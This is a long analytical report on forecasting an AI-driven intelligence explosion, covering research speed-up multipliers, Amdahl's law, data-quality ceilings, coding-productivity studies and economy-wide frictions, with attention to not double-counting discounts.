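The human-only time already includes failed ideas, duplicated work and diminishing returns, so a discount for these frictions belongs in the multiplier only if AI would change them. The multiplier of 25 already includes several discounts. If every researcher worked 30 times as fast, they would have a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of thought, so Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate a speed-up of 7 instead of 30. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds research up by a further factor of only 3, because a large workforce can't divide up all the work. That corresponds to a λ of about 0.32 for parallel labour. However, the 3 comes from brainstorming, and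 their range of 1.5 to 6 corresponds to a λ between 0.12 and 0.53.

Making every researcher as good as the best multiplies the estimate by 2.5. The last factor roughly halves the result, because copies of one AI system may share blind spots. This discount is legitimate in principle, since past research benefited from differences among human researchers. The product of the factors is 26, close to the 25 that Kokotajlo and Lifland use. A critic who cuts the 25 again because AI researchers would crowd each other or compete for chips is repeating discounts they have already made.

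Training time is a harder case. If the human-only estimate includes a 90-day training run, dividing the estimate by 25 shrinks the run to less than four days. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply in a footnote that retraining is unlikely to determine whether an explosion happens, and that the AI systems in their scenario mostly don't need retraining from scratch after the first milestone. Davidson's analysis agrees with the first point, but his simulated explosions took two or three times as long with retraining. The forecast's speed therefore depends on the second point, or on developers having shortened their runs in advance.

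### The objection from Amdahl's law

Under Amdahl's law, from computer science, the part of a process that doesn't speed up limits the speed-up of the whole. If a share s of the time can't be reduced and the rest of the work becomes k times as fast, the whole process becomes 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k) times as fast. In the 100-day example, s is 0.4 and k is 10, which gives a speed-up of about 2.2. The speed-up could not exceed 2.5 even if research became infinitely fast.

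Newman (2025) argued in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that multipliers in the hundreds or thousands require AI to accelerate almost every detail of AI development. Besides running experiments, developers have to collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety. He imagined 200 such activities, each at least 0.1 per cent of the work. If AI could not speed up ten of them, at least 1 per cent of the work would stay at human speed, and progress could be at most 100 times as fast. For a multiplier of 2,000, at most 0.05 per cent of the work could stay at human speed.

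Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a version of this objection by arguing that the time researchers now spend on each task does not cap overall progress, because AI could also choose better experiments. Even if running experiments took half of researchers' time and AI could not speed it up, progress could more than double if researchers learned more from each experiment. In the 100-day example, a developer that needed half as many cycles to make the same progress would move about 4.3 times as fast, even though each cycle still took 46 days.

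Newman thought this answer treated progress as the product of two factors, when research involves many activities that can't all substitute for one another. He also expected AI to learn to carry out experiments long before it developed good judgement about them.

In the discussion that followed, Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that the superhuman AI researcher milestone, by definition, requires AI to match or beat human researchers even at the tasks where it is weakest. Another reply applied this definition to Newman's example. If AI were only as good as humans at the ten difficult activities but did them 30 times as fast, the cap would rise from 100 to 3,000.

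Newman accepted the point and, in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* (2025), withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI reached each milestone. He added that he might now expect the milestones to take longer to reach, because they required more than he had realised. This avoids counting the same obstacle twice. A task that is hard to automate delays the arrival of a system that can do everything, so forecasters can't also assume that the task slows the system down after it arrives.

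But experiments and training runs take time on chips no matter how the terms are defined or how capable the researchers are. Newman still doubted that AI could achieve such large speed-ups with a nearly fixed supply of compute, data and human experts.

He had also suggested a general allowance because projects tend to take longer than planned. One reply was that delays common to human and AI research "divide both sides equally" and cancel out of the multiplier. Such delays could still lengthen the human-only times, which are forecasts rather than records of past projects, so an allowance for optimism is reasonable there. Raising the 19 years by half would lengthen the second step from about 3.6 months to 5.3. A modeller who also divided the multipliers by 1.5 for the same reason would count the allowance twice and get 8 months.

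### What the later model changed

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, released its *AI Futures Model* in December 2025. The new model treats several of these frictions explicitly. It simulates coding, computing power for experiments and research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments. At Lifland's median settings, the superhuman coder arrives in December 2031, about five years later than in a comparable version of the old timelines model.

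About one of those five years comes from including experiment compute, because labour was the only input to software progress in the old timelines model. Another two come from expecting less help from AI before it can do all the coding. Part of that change corrects an error about diminishing returns. The old model implied that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would grow twice as fast forever, however hard new ideas became to find. Updated parameters and slower projected growth in compute and staff account for about a year each. The corrections for experiment compute and diminishing returns add frictions that the old model left out, so they don't count anything twice.

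A slower takeoff is also more likely under the new model. In the old takeoff model, each doubling of AI's research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new one, at median settings, each doubling would take 1.2 times as long as the one before if only research taste improved. Growing compute and better coding make the takeoff faster than that figure suggests, and the model still gives a 38 per cent chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old median.

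According to the AI Futures Project, the new model already includes most of the adjustments that Davidson and Houlden made to r by hand. Applying their cuts for hardware or worsening returns to the model's output would therefore correct for those factors twice.

Lifland still adjusts the results for things the model omits. He moves his median date for full coding automation from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of possible mistakes in the model and data shortages. He thinks the allowance for unknown mistakes should be smaller than for the earlier model, because the group has tested this one more thoroughly. For takeoff, he adjusts towards faster progress, raising the chance of going from full coding automation to superintelligence within three years from 43 to 60 per cent. His main reasons are that AI could also automate hardware production and much of the wider economy, and that AI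 researchers could switch to research that needs less computing power.

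## Human-made training data as a past advantage that may end

Growing hardware was not the only help that past researchers had. They also had a huge stock of human writing, code and expertise on which to train AI systems. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson asks how a software intelligence explosion would go once AI systems outgrow that stock. He distinguishes between three possible shortages:

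- Quantity: developers need more data of a kind they already have.
- Quality: they need data that demonstrate the same skills at a higher level.
- Coverage: they need data on skills that the training set lacks.

Davidson rejects a discount for quantity but accepts discounts for quality and coverage. He would be surprised if the shortages made the explosion take more than twice as long. His main model with Houlden gives a 56 per cent chance of more than three years' AI progress within one year, and doubling the time would lower that chance by up to 15 percentage points.

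### Why quantity needs no discount

Developers have increased the quantity of training data by orders of magnitude. They can't keep doing that on fixed hardware, because processing more data takes more computing power. But software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data, so a forecast that extrapolates it doesn't depend on data continuing to grow. A modeller who lowers the forecast because that growth will end is subtracting gains that were never included.

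A sceptic might reply that researchers found those software improvements by running ever more experiments, which needed ever more data. Davidson answers that the experiments did need more compute, but that researchers can reuse the same data.

The measurements don't cleanly separate data from software, because part of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues accounted for came from training smaller models on more data. Davidson counts algorithms that work better at larger scale as a compute bottleneck rather than a data bottleneck, though he thinks they could halve r and block an explosion. A modeller who has already cut r for hardware scale shouldn't make a second cut for data that has also stopped growing.

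### The human-quality ceiling

Davidson thinks a large part of measured software progress may have come from better data. Developers filtered out poor text, paid experts to record how they solve problems, and turned existing software into practice environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. All these methods draw on what people already know or have already made.

Davidson calls the best data that developers can easily get from people the human-quality ceiling. A skilled undergraduate's demonstration is below it, and a future superintelligence's would be above it. To exceed it, AI systems have to create better examples than any they have seen, for instance by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual and then training on the result, which uses scarce compute. Davidson doesn't expect progress to stop at the ceiling, because setting a hard problem and checking the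 answer is often easier than solving it, and because human experts already build some environments that produce data above the ceiling.

This is a past advantage that ends, so some discount is justified. Its size depends on the share of past progress that came from better data, q, and on how fast data quality improves above the ceiling, as a fraction f of its former speed. If the rest of software progress continues as before, the new pace is 1 − q(1 − f) times the old one. The table shows how many times as long each step would take. The inputs are illustrative, since Davidson doesn't estimate either number.

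| Share of past progress from better data | Quality improves half as fast | Quality improves a quarter as fast | Quality stops improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 1.7 times | 2.5 times | 5 times |

If data quality stops improving altogether, Davidson's limit of a twofold delay still holds if better data accounted for half of past progress, but not if it accounted for 80 per cent. Reed (2026) leans towards a high share in *The Goodhart Singularity*, citing Anson Ho and Beren Millidge for the view that most of the gain in capability per unit of compute came from better data rather than better algorithms.

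### New techniques without a literature

Davidson's other discount is for what he calls a paradigm tax. He starts the explosion at the point where a company's AI systems, working alone, would make about as much research progress as its human researchers working alone. He expects AI at that point to be faster and more numerous than the human researchers but worse at learning from few examples. Today's language models train on 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person processes in a lifetime.

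AI systems know the transformer well because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs that use it. When AI systems invent an equally important technique, no such material will exist. They could write a few papers about it, but AI systems learn too inefficiently for that to be enough. They would have to generate many varied examples, and developers often find that models learn less from AI-written data than from human-written data. For a while, AI could therefore fall below human level at using the techniques it invented.

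Human researchers also had to learn new techniques from scratch. In 2017 nobody had years of experience with transformers, and people had to learn them while the field was already moving on. The historical pace of progress therefore already includes this slowdown, and a modeller should discount only for the extra slowdown that AI systems face. Davidson expects the extra slowdown to disappear eventually, since thousands of copies could practise a new technique at the same time.

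### Whether the handicap is the same at every step

Davidson argues that both frictions slow the explosion without preventing acceleration. Losing the advantage of human-made training data makes the first step above human level harder, but it makes the next step harder by about the same factor. In his illustration, the first step would have taken 4 months and the second 1 month. Without that advantage they take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second is still four times as fast. This constant friction lowers the pace but leaves r unchanged.

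The illustration has an unusually large margin, because the second step would have to take six times as long as expected to match the first. At Davidson and Houlden's medians, each early doubling of software is only about 3 per cent shorter than the last, so a handicap that lengthened doublings by 50 per cent at first, and by about 110 per cent ten doublings later, would cancel the acceleration.

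There are reasons to expect some growth of this kind. Davidson says human experts will keep contributing until fairly deep into the explosion, so only part of the handicap would apply to the first steps. He calls the result a one-time slowdown, but if the handicap took ten doublings to build up, it would affect much of a forecast that covers 24. The handicap would also grow if AI systems found it harder to check their own work as that work became more advanced. Proofs and computer programs are fairly easy to check, but judgements about which research direction will produce results in a year are not.

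A reader of the Forethought post suggested that acceleration might be difficult or impossible until AI systems learn about as efficiently as people, because researchers at a moving frontier need to develop good judgement from few examples. Davidson accepts that AI systems learn less efficiently, but expects companies to work around this with better training methods and synthetic data.

AI systems' handicap with new techniques could also shrink. Once they can master a new technique from limited material, a change of paradigm no longer slows them down for lack of training data, and later steps speed up.

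In a footnote, Davidson gives another reason why the ceiling might even raise r. If better data become gradually harder to find as developers approach the ceiling, past progress already includes this worsening friction, which would stop worsening once they pass the ceiling. For example, if λ is 1 and the friction had cut the pace by a tenth with each doubling of software, a measured r of 1.4 would rise to about 1.8 when the friction levelled off. Davidson thinks a sudden change at the ceiling is more likely, because extracting existing knowledge and creating new knowledge are different tasks.

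### Looking for a slowdown in recent progress

Davidson suggests a way to check how large the quality discount is. In many fields, the training data are already close to the level of top experts. If software progress in those fields hasn't slowed, which he considers plausible, the discount is probably small.

The check fits badly with his view that the change is sudden. If data get harder to improve only above the ceiling, progress should look normal up to that point, and a modeller can learn little from the lack of a slowdown. If they get harder to improve gradually, the check works, but the friction is already embedded and needs no discount unless it gets worse. Fields that have passed the ceiling provide better evidence. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of training by playing against itself, and AI systems can now generate mathematics problems and keep only those with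 verified answers. Results are easy to verify in both cases, so they don't establish what would happen to research judgement.

Developers have also been spending much more on data, which could hide a growing friction. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year over the past two years. Davidson reports that Mercor, a marketplace for expert workers, had annualised revenue of roughly $2 billion by mid-2026, though he warns that such figures overstate how much expert labour goes into leading models. If progress stays steady while spending on data grows quickly, each dollar buys less progress. *State of play of AI progress*, in the newsletter Interconnects, similarly says that each further task in AI development generally costs more to solve. It adds that laboratories buy training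 data almost identical to the tests, which makes their rising scores less impressive.

Overall progress shows no obvious slowdown. Davidson thinks a shortage of good internet text held progress back in 2025, but that reinforcement learning made up for the loss. Most recent estimates of efficiency growth in language models range from threefold to tenfold a year or more. In early 2026 a team from Wharton fitted several curves to METR's time horizons and predicted that growth would level off. The next model's time horizon was well above the prediction, as Scott Alexander recounts in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026).

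These results are evidence against a large friction already slowing AI progress as a whole. But the time horizons come mainly from software tasks, where checking is relatively easy, and they also benefited from growing compute. A better test would compare fields at different distances from the ceiling and measure progress per dollar spent on data.

### Missing data and scarce experts

Reed doubts that better learning algorithms can solve the problem, because the data for most tasks don't exist. The internet contains plenty of writing about running a company but hardly any record of the steps involved. He compares training on such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Code is an exception, since the text is the work itself. He also doubts that AI systems in a data centre could tell whether they were improving. On SWE-bench, a coding test, the software's maintainers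 would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted.

His essay is mainly about whether automated AI research would quickly produce superhuman ability in every other field. Davidson expects it would in competitive industries, within about a year of the explosion. He argues that learning algorithms transfer between fields much better than trained systems do, and that a thousand people recording their work for four months would produce about 300 years of experience in a job. Their views on software progress could both be right even though they disagree about this.

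In an interview with Transformer, Reed applied the argument to AI research itself. He said that much of what researchers know about designing experiments or running huge computing clusters exists only in their heads, and that collecting it would take months or years. Many small delays could lengthen a takeoff by several years.

Some of these delays would come before full automation. Davidson agrees that missing data might significantly delay full automation, partly because few records show good research judgement. As with Newman's hard-to-automate tasks, a modeller who moves the date of full automation back for this reason shouldn't also slow the explosion after it. But Reed thinks an automated researcher would be bad at inventing new paradigms. If so, that handicap would persist after AI had matched humans at today's methods.

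The supply of top experts is also limited today, according to Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for several leading developers. He told Transformer that if developers try to build environments too quickly, "you'll just produce slop." The historical pace already reflects this scarcity. It would get worse only if research became ten times as fast while the environments still depended on human experts, who can't work ten times as fast.

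### Trends that outlasted their causes

A more general argument holds that forecasters shouldn't discount for an exhausted source of progress at all. Lizka, a researcher at Forethought, made this argument in August 2025 in *Lizka's Quick takes*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. She argued that people who object to extrapolating a rising curve are often right that whatever drives it will run out, but something unexpected replaces the driver and the curve keeps rising. On this view, the long-run trend is a stack of S-shaped curves, each of which rises quickly and then flattens.

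Drexler (2025), in *The Bypass Principle*, argues that forecasters miss the replacements because an existing obstacle is concrete and obvious, but the ways around it are not. Most of his examples are about companies adopting AI. They include splitting a job into parts that AI can do and replacing an organisation that won't change.

If the argument is right, a trend measured over many years already includes the periods when old drivers ran out and the waits for new ones. Suppose software doubles every 6 months for three years and then makes no progress for a year while researchers look for a new approach. Over the full four years it doubles six times, or once every 8 months. A modeller who starts from 8 months and adds a year's delay for the next gap counts the gap twice. She needs to add the delay if she measured only the three good years and got 6 months, because that rate leaves the gap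 out.

Commenters on the thread questioned how reliable the replacements are. One, titotal, asked why each new development should arrive just in time, and pointed out that the argument doesn't predict how long the flat stretches last. AI research has had long "winters", though Ben West replied that they are hard to see in a graph of chess performance. Lizka said that simple extrapolation deserves some weight because it has done well, but that she wasn't claiming growth would be exactly exponential.

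Eli Rose asked what kinds of trends people have extrapolated successfully. He said that someone who extrapolated Spanish GDP in 2009 might have been badly wrong about the next ten years. He also gave the example of world population, which grew exponentially for centuries, though there are good reasons to think it won't keep doing so. West thought that predictions of slower population growth had a notoriously bad record. Gregory Lewis disagreed, saying that the growth rate peaked about 60 years ago and the population has grown roughly linearly since then.

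Lewis argues that almost every growth curve eventually levels off, because exponential growth reaches physical limits surprisingly soon. A population of 1,000 people growing at 0.9 per cent a year would match the number of atoms in the observable universe in about 20,000 years. But the turning point is very hard to predict, because an S-curve looks just like an exponential in its early stages. With no other information, Lewis weakly favours an early turning point, but he thinks knowing the underlying causes usually gives much better evidence.

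Some of the trends Alexander describes continued longer than forecasters expected, but another stopped. For years, United Nations forecasters wrongly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters made the same mistake about the growth of solar power. Alexander chose these cases because the forecasts failed, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. He also describes the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engines until nobody had enough reason to pay for the next one, so a forecast that counted on another generation would have been wrong.

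Alexander suggests assuming that a process forecasters don't understand will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which gives a 22 per cent chance that the trend ends within two years. In a takeoff, the answer depends on whether the modeller counts years or progress. Davidson and Houlden's median forecast fits three years' progress into six months. The rule gives a 7 per cent chance that the trend breaks in that time if the modeller counts years, but a 30 per cent chance if drivers run out after a certain amount of progress. Ten years' progress would raise the second figure to 59 per cent.

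The argument from past replacements is also weaker for human data than for most obstacles. When internet text ran short, developers turned to paid experts and to practice environments built from human software, both of which still drew on human knowledge. A replacement that works above the human-quality ceiling could not rely on that knowledge. The obvious candidate is data that AI systems generate and check themselves, but so far such data have worked best in fields such as mathematics and coding.

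## Faster coding and the smaller rise in finished output

Coding is one of the fields where AI systems can check their own work, and it leaves plenty of records for a modeller to count. The same developers can look 17 times as productive with AI if she counts lines written, but only 1.3 times as productive if she counts finished products. The second count already includes the effect of later frictions, such as review, testing and preparing a product for users. The right discount for friction therefore depends on which stage of the work she measures.

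### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They combined the public record with internal Microsoft data to find out when each developer adopted three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task on their own. Because many developers who seemed not to use AI were probably using it privately, they compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier.

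Developers who had adopted all three tools made 2.8 times as many commits (saved bundles of related changes) but only 1.3 times as many releases (packaged versions of a program). The last two columns of the table are this report's own calculations.

| What the modeller counts | Multiple after adopting all three tools | Factor needed to predict releases | Result if she applies the factor to releases |
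|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Files changed | 3.9 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Commits | 2.8 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | 0.87 | 1.1 |
| Releases | 1.3 | 1 | 1.3 |

A modeller who calibrates on commits has to multiply her forecast by 1.3/2.8, or 0.46, to predict releases. If her estimate is already based on releases and she applies the same factor, she gets 1.3 × 0.46, or 0.6. She would then predict that AI cuts the number of releases by 40 per cent, when the study found a rise of 30 per cent.

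The factor of 0.46 is only an illustration. It reflects the combined effect of all three tools, which is why MIT Sloan's summary of the study describes the gain in coding as "up to 180%". Autocomplete alone raised commits by 36 per cent and releases by 10 per cent, which gives a factor of 0.81. An elasticity transfers better from one tool to another. Each one per cent rise in commits went with a rise in releases of about 0.31 per cent for autocomplete and 0.25 per cent for all three tools together. A modeller who wrongly applied the 0.25 elasticity to releases would predict a rise of 7 per cent instead of 30, which is far too low, though applying the 0.46 factor would predict a fall.

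Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work still needed to review code and prepare releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which makes the two strong complements. If both are initially equally important at some stage of production and human effort stays fixed, even unlimited AI output would raise that stage's output by only about 26 per cent.

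This bottleneck depends on humans doing the remaining work. After full automation, AI systems would do that work too, so a modeller shouldn't apply the 0.46 to that period. The same issue arises in the dispute over Amdahl's law.

Releases are also an imperfect measure of output, because one release may contain more improvements than another. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. In four large app marketplaces, they found more new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The data don't show whether the extra apps are poor or users need time to find them.

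### A company that doubled its pull requests

Public data also miss most of the software that companies write for themselves or for other businesses. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target for engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before they merge it into the shared code.

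The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption and subtracted the changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI use at April 2026 levels multiplied output by 1.46. Two other methods gave average effects of 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows with use.

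Pull requests for the whole company rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The company handled the difference mainly by changing how it reviewed code:

- The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent.
- The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.
- The share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

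He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. For example, developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes. But their measures would miss many defects and don't show whether the code has become harder to maintain.

Merged pull requests have already passed whatever review the company required, so a modeller who calibrates on them should not deduct again for slow reviewers. She may need a further deduction if her forecast assumes thorough human review, because part of the company's gain came from reviewing less. In the figures above, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by only about two thirds. That increase might be more relevant than the 2.09 figure for an AI company that insisted on human review of changes to its training code.

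### Randomised trials

Developers in both studies chose when to adopt AI, and eager adopters may differ from other people in ways the comparisons don't remove. Randomised trials avoid this problem. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer et al., 2025) combined trials at three companies, covering 4,867 developers in total. Access to autocomplete raised the number of completed tasks by 26 per cent, with a standard error of 10 percentage points.

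METR (2026) reported two trials with newer tools. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. In the first trial, in early 2025, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. In the second, which began in August 2025, ten developers from the first trial needed 18 per cent less time with AI, and 47 new participants needed 4 per cent less. The confidence intervals for both estimates from the second trial include zero.

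METR considers the second result unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The study therefore missed tasks on which AI would have saved the most time.

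The time a developer spends on a task includes fixing the AI's mistakes, which a count of lines of code ignores, but usually not waiting for someone else to approve the change. A modeller who starts from task times should therefore discount for later stages, but not for the developer's own debugging, which those times already include.

### What the AI laboratories report

The figures below on AI companies' own use of AI are all self-reported. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its AI system Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This share can't calibrate a takeoff model because it doesn't measure speed. Claude could write 80 per cent of the code whether the total amount of code had grown eightfold or not at all.

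Anthropic's other figures do measure speed or output, at different points in the process.

| Anthropic's figure | What it measures | What still separates it from better AI |
|---|---|---|
| A small training program runs 52 times as fast after Claude rewrites it | Optimisation towards a fixed goal | Choosing useful goals and finding out whether changes work in large models |
| The typical engineer merges 8 times as much code a day as in 2024 | Quantity of code | Usefulness of the code, experiments and training runs |
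| Research staff estimate that they produce 4 times as much as they would without AI | Output on each person's own projects | Choosing between projects, combining results and perhaps waiting for compute |

The company calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. It thinks the real gain at the time of the March 2026 staff survey was somewhat below fourfold. Human code review has become a bottleneck there too, and employees now have far more ideas than the company can pursue.

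Spending on AI is an even less direct measure of finished progress. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's use of AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. But spending can rise much faster than output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on the main coding tool rose about 20-fold per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

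A takeoff model needs a measure of finished progress. The historical base pace and r are estimated from such measures, so they already reflect bad code, slow review and abandoned projects. If a modeller lowered either parameter because coding gains shrink before release, she would count those frictions twice. But if she uses a coding figure to estimate how much AI now speeds up research, she does need to reduce that figure to account for them.

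METR's test on NanoGPT, a small language model, shows how an output measure already includes losses from earlier stages of the work. People had made the model's training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that each further one per cent speedup took roughly 16 hours of human work, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. Most of that time went into ideas that didn't work, so a modeller who uses the 16-hour figure and adds an allowance for failed ideas would count them twice.

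Early gains can mislead even at this end of the process. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If agents mostly take the low-hanging fruit, as several researchers have observed, their first improvements will be easier than later ones. Discounting the early gains for this would be a double count only if the modeller's r already accounts for improvements getting harder.

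### The estimate of the feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues combine measurements from both ends of the process. They judge whether acceleration could sustain itself by multiplying three quantities:

- The return to research is r, which they set to 1.
- The response of capability to efficiency comes from the scores of finished models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A 2.7-fold rise in training compute adds about 6.5 points, and they assume that better algorithms help as much as the same increase in compute.
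- The response of research effort to capability is the amount by which a more capable AI raises useful research effort. They have almost no direct evidence for it.

The product must exceed 1, so their threshold of 15 per cent a point is simply 1/6.5.

The return to research already reflects the frictions of past research, and the index scores come from finished models. But for the missing quantity, Cunningham and colleagues use a fourfold estimate from Anthropic's staff. They spread it over the 16-point gain between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 to get an estimate of 9 per cent a point.

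Any discount for the gap between faster work and finished research therefore applies only to the 9 per cent. A modeller who also cuts the return to research counts the same losses twice.

The result depends heavily on which figure the modeller uses. If she uses Anthropic's eightfold rise in code instead of the staff estimate, she gets 13 per cent a point, close to the threshold. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give 2 to 4 per cent. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a 12-fold rise in research effort over the 16 points. These comparisons are rough because the figures cover somewhat different periods and groups of people.

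Cunningham and colleagues warn that research effort tends to rise less than people's speed on their own tasks, because labour is only one of the inputs. If labour accounts for a third of research spending and experiment compute stays fixed, a fourfold rise in labour productivity increases research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent a point. A modeller needs to correct for this if Anthropic's staff took "output" to mean coding and analysis. If they meant completed experiments, they had already allowed for the wait for chips, and the correction would count it twice.

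The calculation also leaves out growth in the computing power that runs AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that internal coding's share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months, but Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what laboratories spend on this compute. They think the spending was small in 2024, when researchers measured the threefold yearly growth in efficiency behind their r of 1. Anyone who uses a newer growth figure should also count this compute as research effort, or they will credit human researchers and experiments with progress that AI labour helped to make.

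Amdahl's law also applies to compute. If two processes each use half of the compute for training and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, training as a whole becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. A forecast that starts from the gain in the improved process needs to be reduced accordingly, but one that starts from total training compute does not.

Two of the paper's authors call its calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026). They are least certain about the link between capability and the rate of algorithmic progress, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

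### A temporary gap or a permanent one

The gap between gains in coding and gains in finished output may close with time, so a forecast that permanently discounts the coding gains could be too slow. Companies needed years to reorganise before they benefited from computers, and AI may require similar changes. At one company, He and colleagues found that pull requests rose about 1.5-fold after three months of AI use but 2-fold after nine. The company had also begun to automate review, the stage that held up its human developers.

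AI systems may also take over other stages of the work that humans now do. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude for a better next step. A separate Claude judge preferred Claude's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time when it came from the best model of November 2025, and 64 per cent of the time when it came from the best model of April 2026. The test favoured the AI because Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher could have done better. When the researcher's choice had been strong, the judge preferred the AI's suggestion only about 20 per cent of the time.

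None of this shows that the gap will disappear. He and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of practice from that of better models, because practice and model quality increased over the same months. Autocomplete has been widely available since 2022, yet its gains also shrink before release, which is some evidence that time alone won't close the gap.

If the gap is a lag, it lowers output temporarily but raises its growth while releases catch up. Suppose commits stay at 2.8 times their old level, and releases take two years to catch up from 1.3 times. A model that permanently multiplied output by 0.46 (1.3/2.8) would forecast less than half the final level. But releases would grow by 47 per cent a year during the catch-up, and a modeller who extrapolated that growth would forecast too much output.

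During a takeoff, the gap between faster coding and finished output could persist even if every delay were temporary. Suppose finished output always lags nine months behind the potential output that faster coding allows. If potential output doubles every year, finished output is 59 per cent of it. If potential output doubles every three months, finished output is only 12.5 per cent of it, although the lag is still nine months. A modeller who expects AI to speed up research but not the reorganisation around it would therefore need a larger discount than today's data suggest. If AI shortens the lag by the same factor as it speeds up research, finished output stays at 59 per cent of potential.

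## Frictions that appear only when the whole economy grows faster

A few companies can speed up AI software using the chips they already own, but faster growth across the economy also requires new chip factories, power stations and buildings, as well as firms that use AI. Some forecasts apply parameters measured in a small field to the whole economy, so they can miss frictions that the field was too small to cause.

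### One buyer and all buyers

A partial-equilibrium analysis studies one market or company and treats prices and incomes everywhere else as fixed. A general-equilibrium analysis lets all markets adjust together, so prices respond to demand and total purchases can't exceed what the economy produces.

Suppose chip makers supply 1 per cent more chips for every 1 per cent rise in price. If a laboratory that buys 1 per cent of the world's chips doubles its order, the price rises by about 1 per cent, and the laboratory pays about 2.02 times as much for twice as many chips. If every buyer doubles its order, the price doubles, and each pays four times as much for twice as many. A modeller who had observed only the laboratory doubling its order alone would conclude that demand does not affect the price of chips.

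Wages respond in the same way. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the American economy up to 2030. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and the economy grows by 15 per cent a year. Wages in cognitive occupations end up 11.5 per cent lower than they would be without AI, while wages in all other occupations end up 34 per cent higher. Those other occupations include the electricians and construction workers who build data centres, so a plan that assumes today's wages would underestimate the cost of building them.

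### What three kinds of history contain

Modellers can calibrate research returns on a single field of software, the hardware industry or the productivity of a whole country. The hardware figure below is an earlier estimate by Davidson used in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the world economy.

| Source of calibration | Returns to research | Economy-wide frictions in the data |
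|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency in single fields | About 1.25 | Hardly any |
| Efficiency of graphics chips, 2006–2022 | 5.2, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1 | Bottlenecks in chip supply, at the growth rates of those years |
| US productivity | 0.25 to 0.33 | Slow adoption, training of workers and competition for scarce inputs, at ordinary growth rates |

The hardware industry has a worldwide supply chain, so its historical data reflect some frictions that software data don't. But the industry was a small part of the economy. GATE puts the industry's research spending at about $100 billion a year, or 0.1 per cent of world output, and spending that small could grow quickly without drawing many engineers or much electricity away from other uses.

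The lower values for US productivity come from Erdil and colleagues, and the 0.33 comes from a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses the Bloom estimate, which sets λ to 1 and β to 3. The 1.25 and the 0.33 measure different outputs, so the drop between them is not the size of the economy-wide friction. In Jones and Tonetti's model, doubling research eventually raises the stock of ideas by a third of a doubling. The same change raises the productivity of machines by 1.4 doublings if the model matches American private business, and by 3.3 if it matches the computer industry. Replacing a software r of 1.25 with 0.33 to include the real economy would therefore mostly change the unit.

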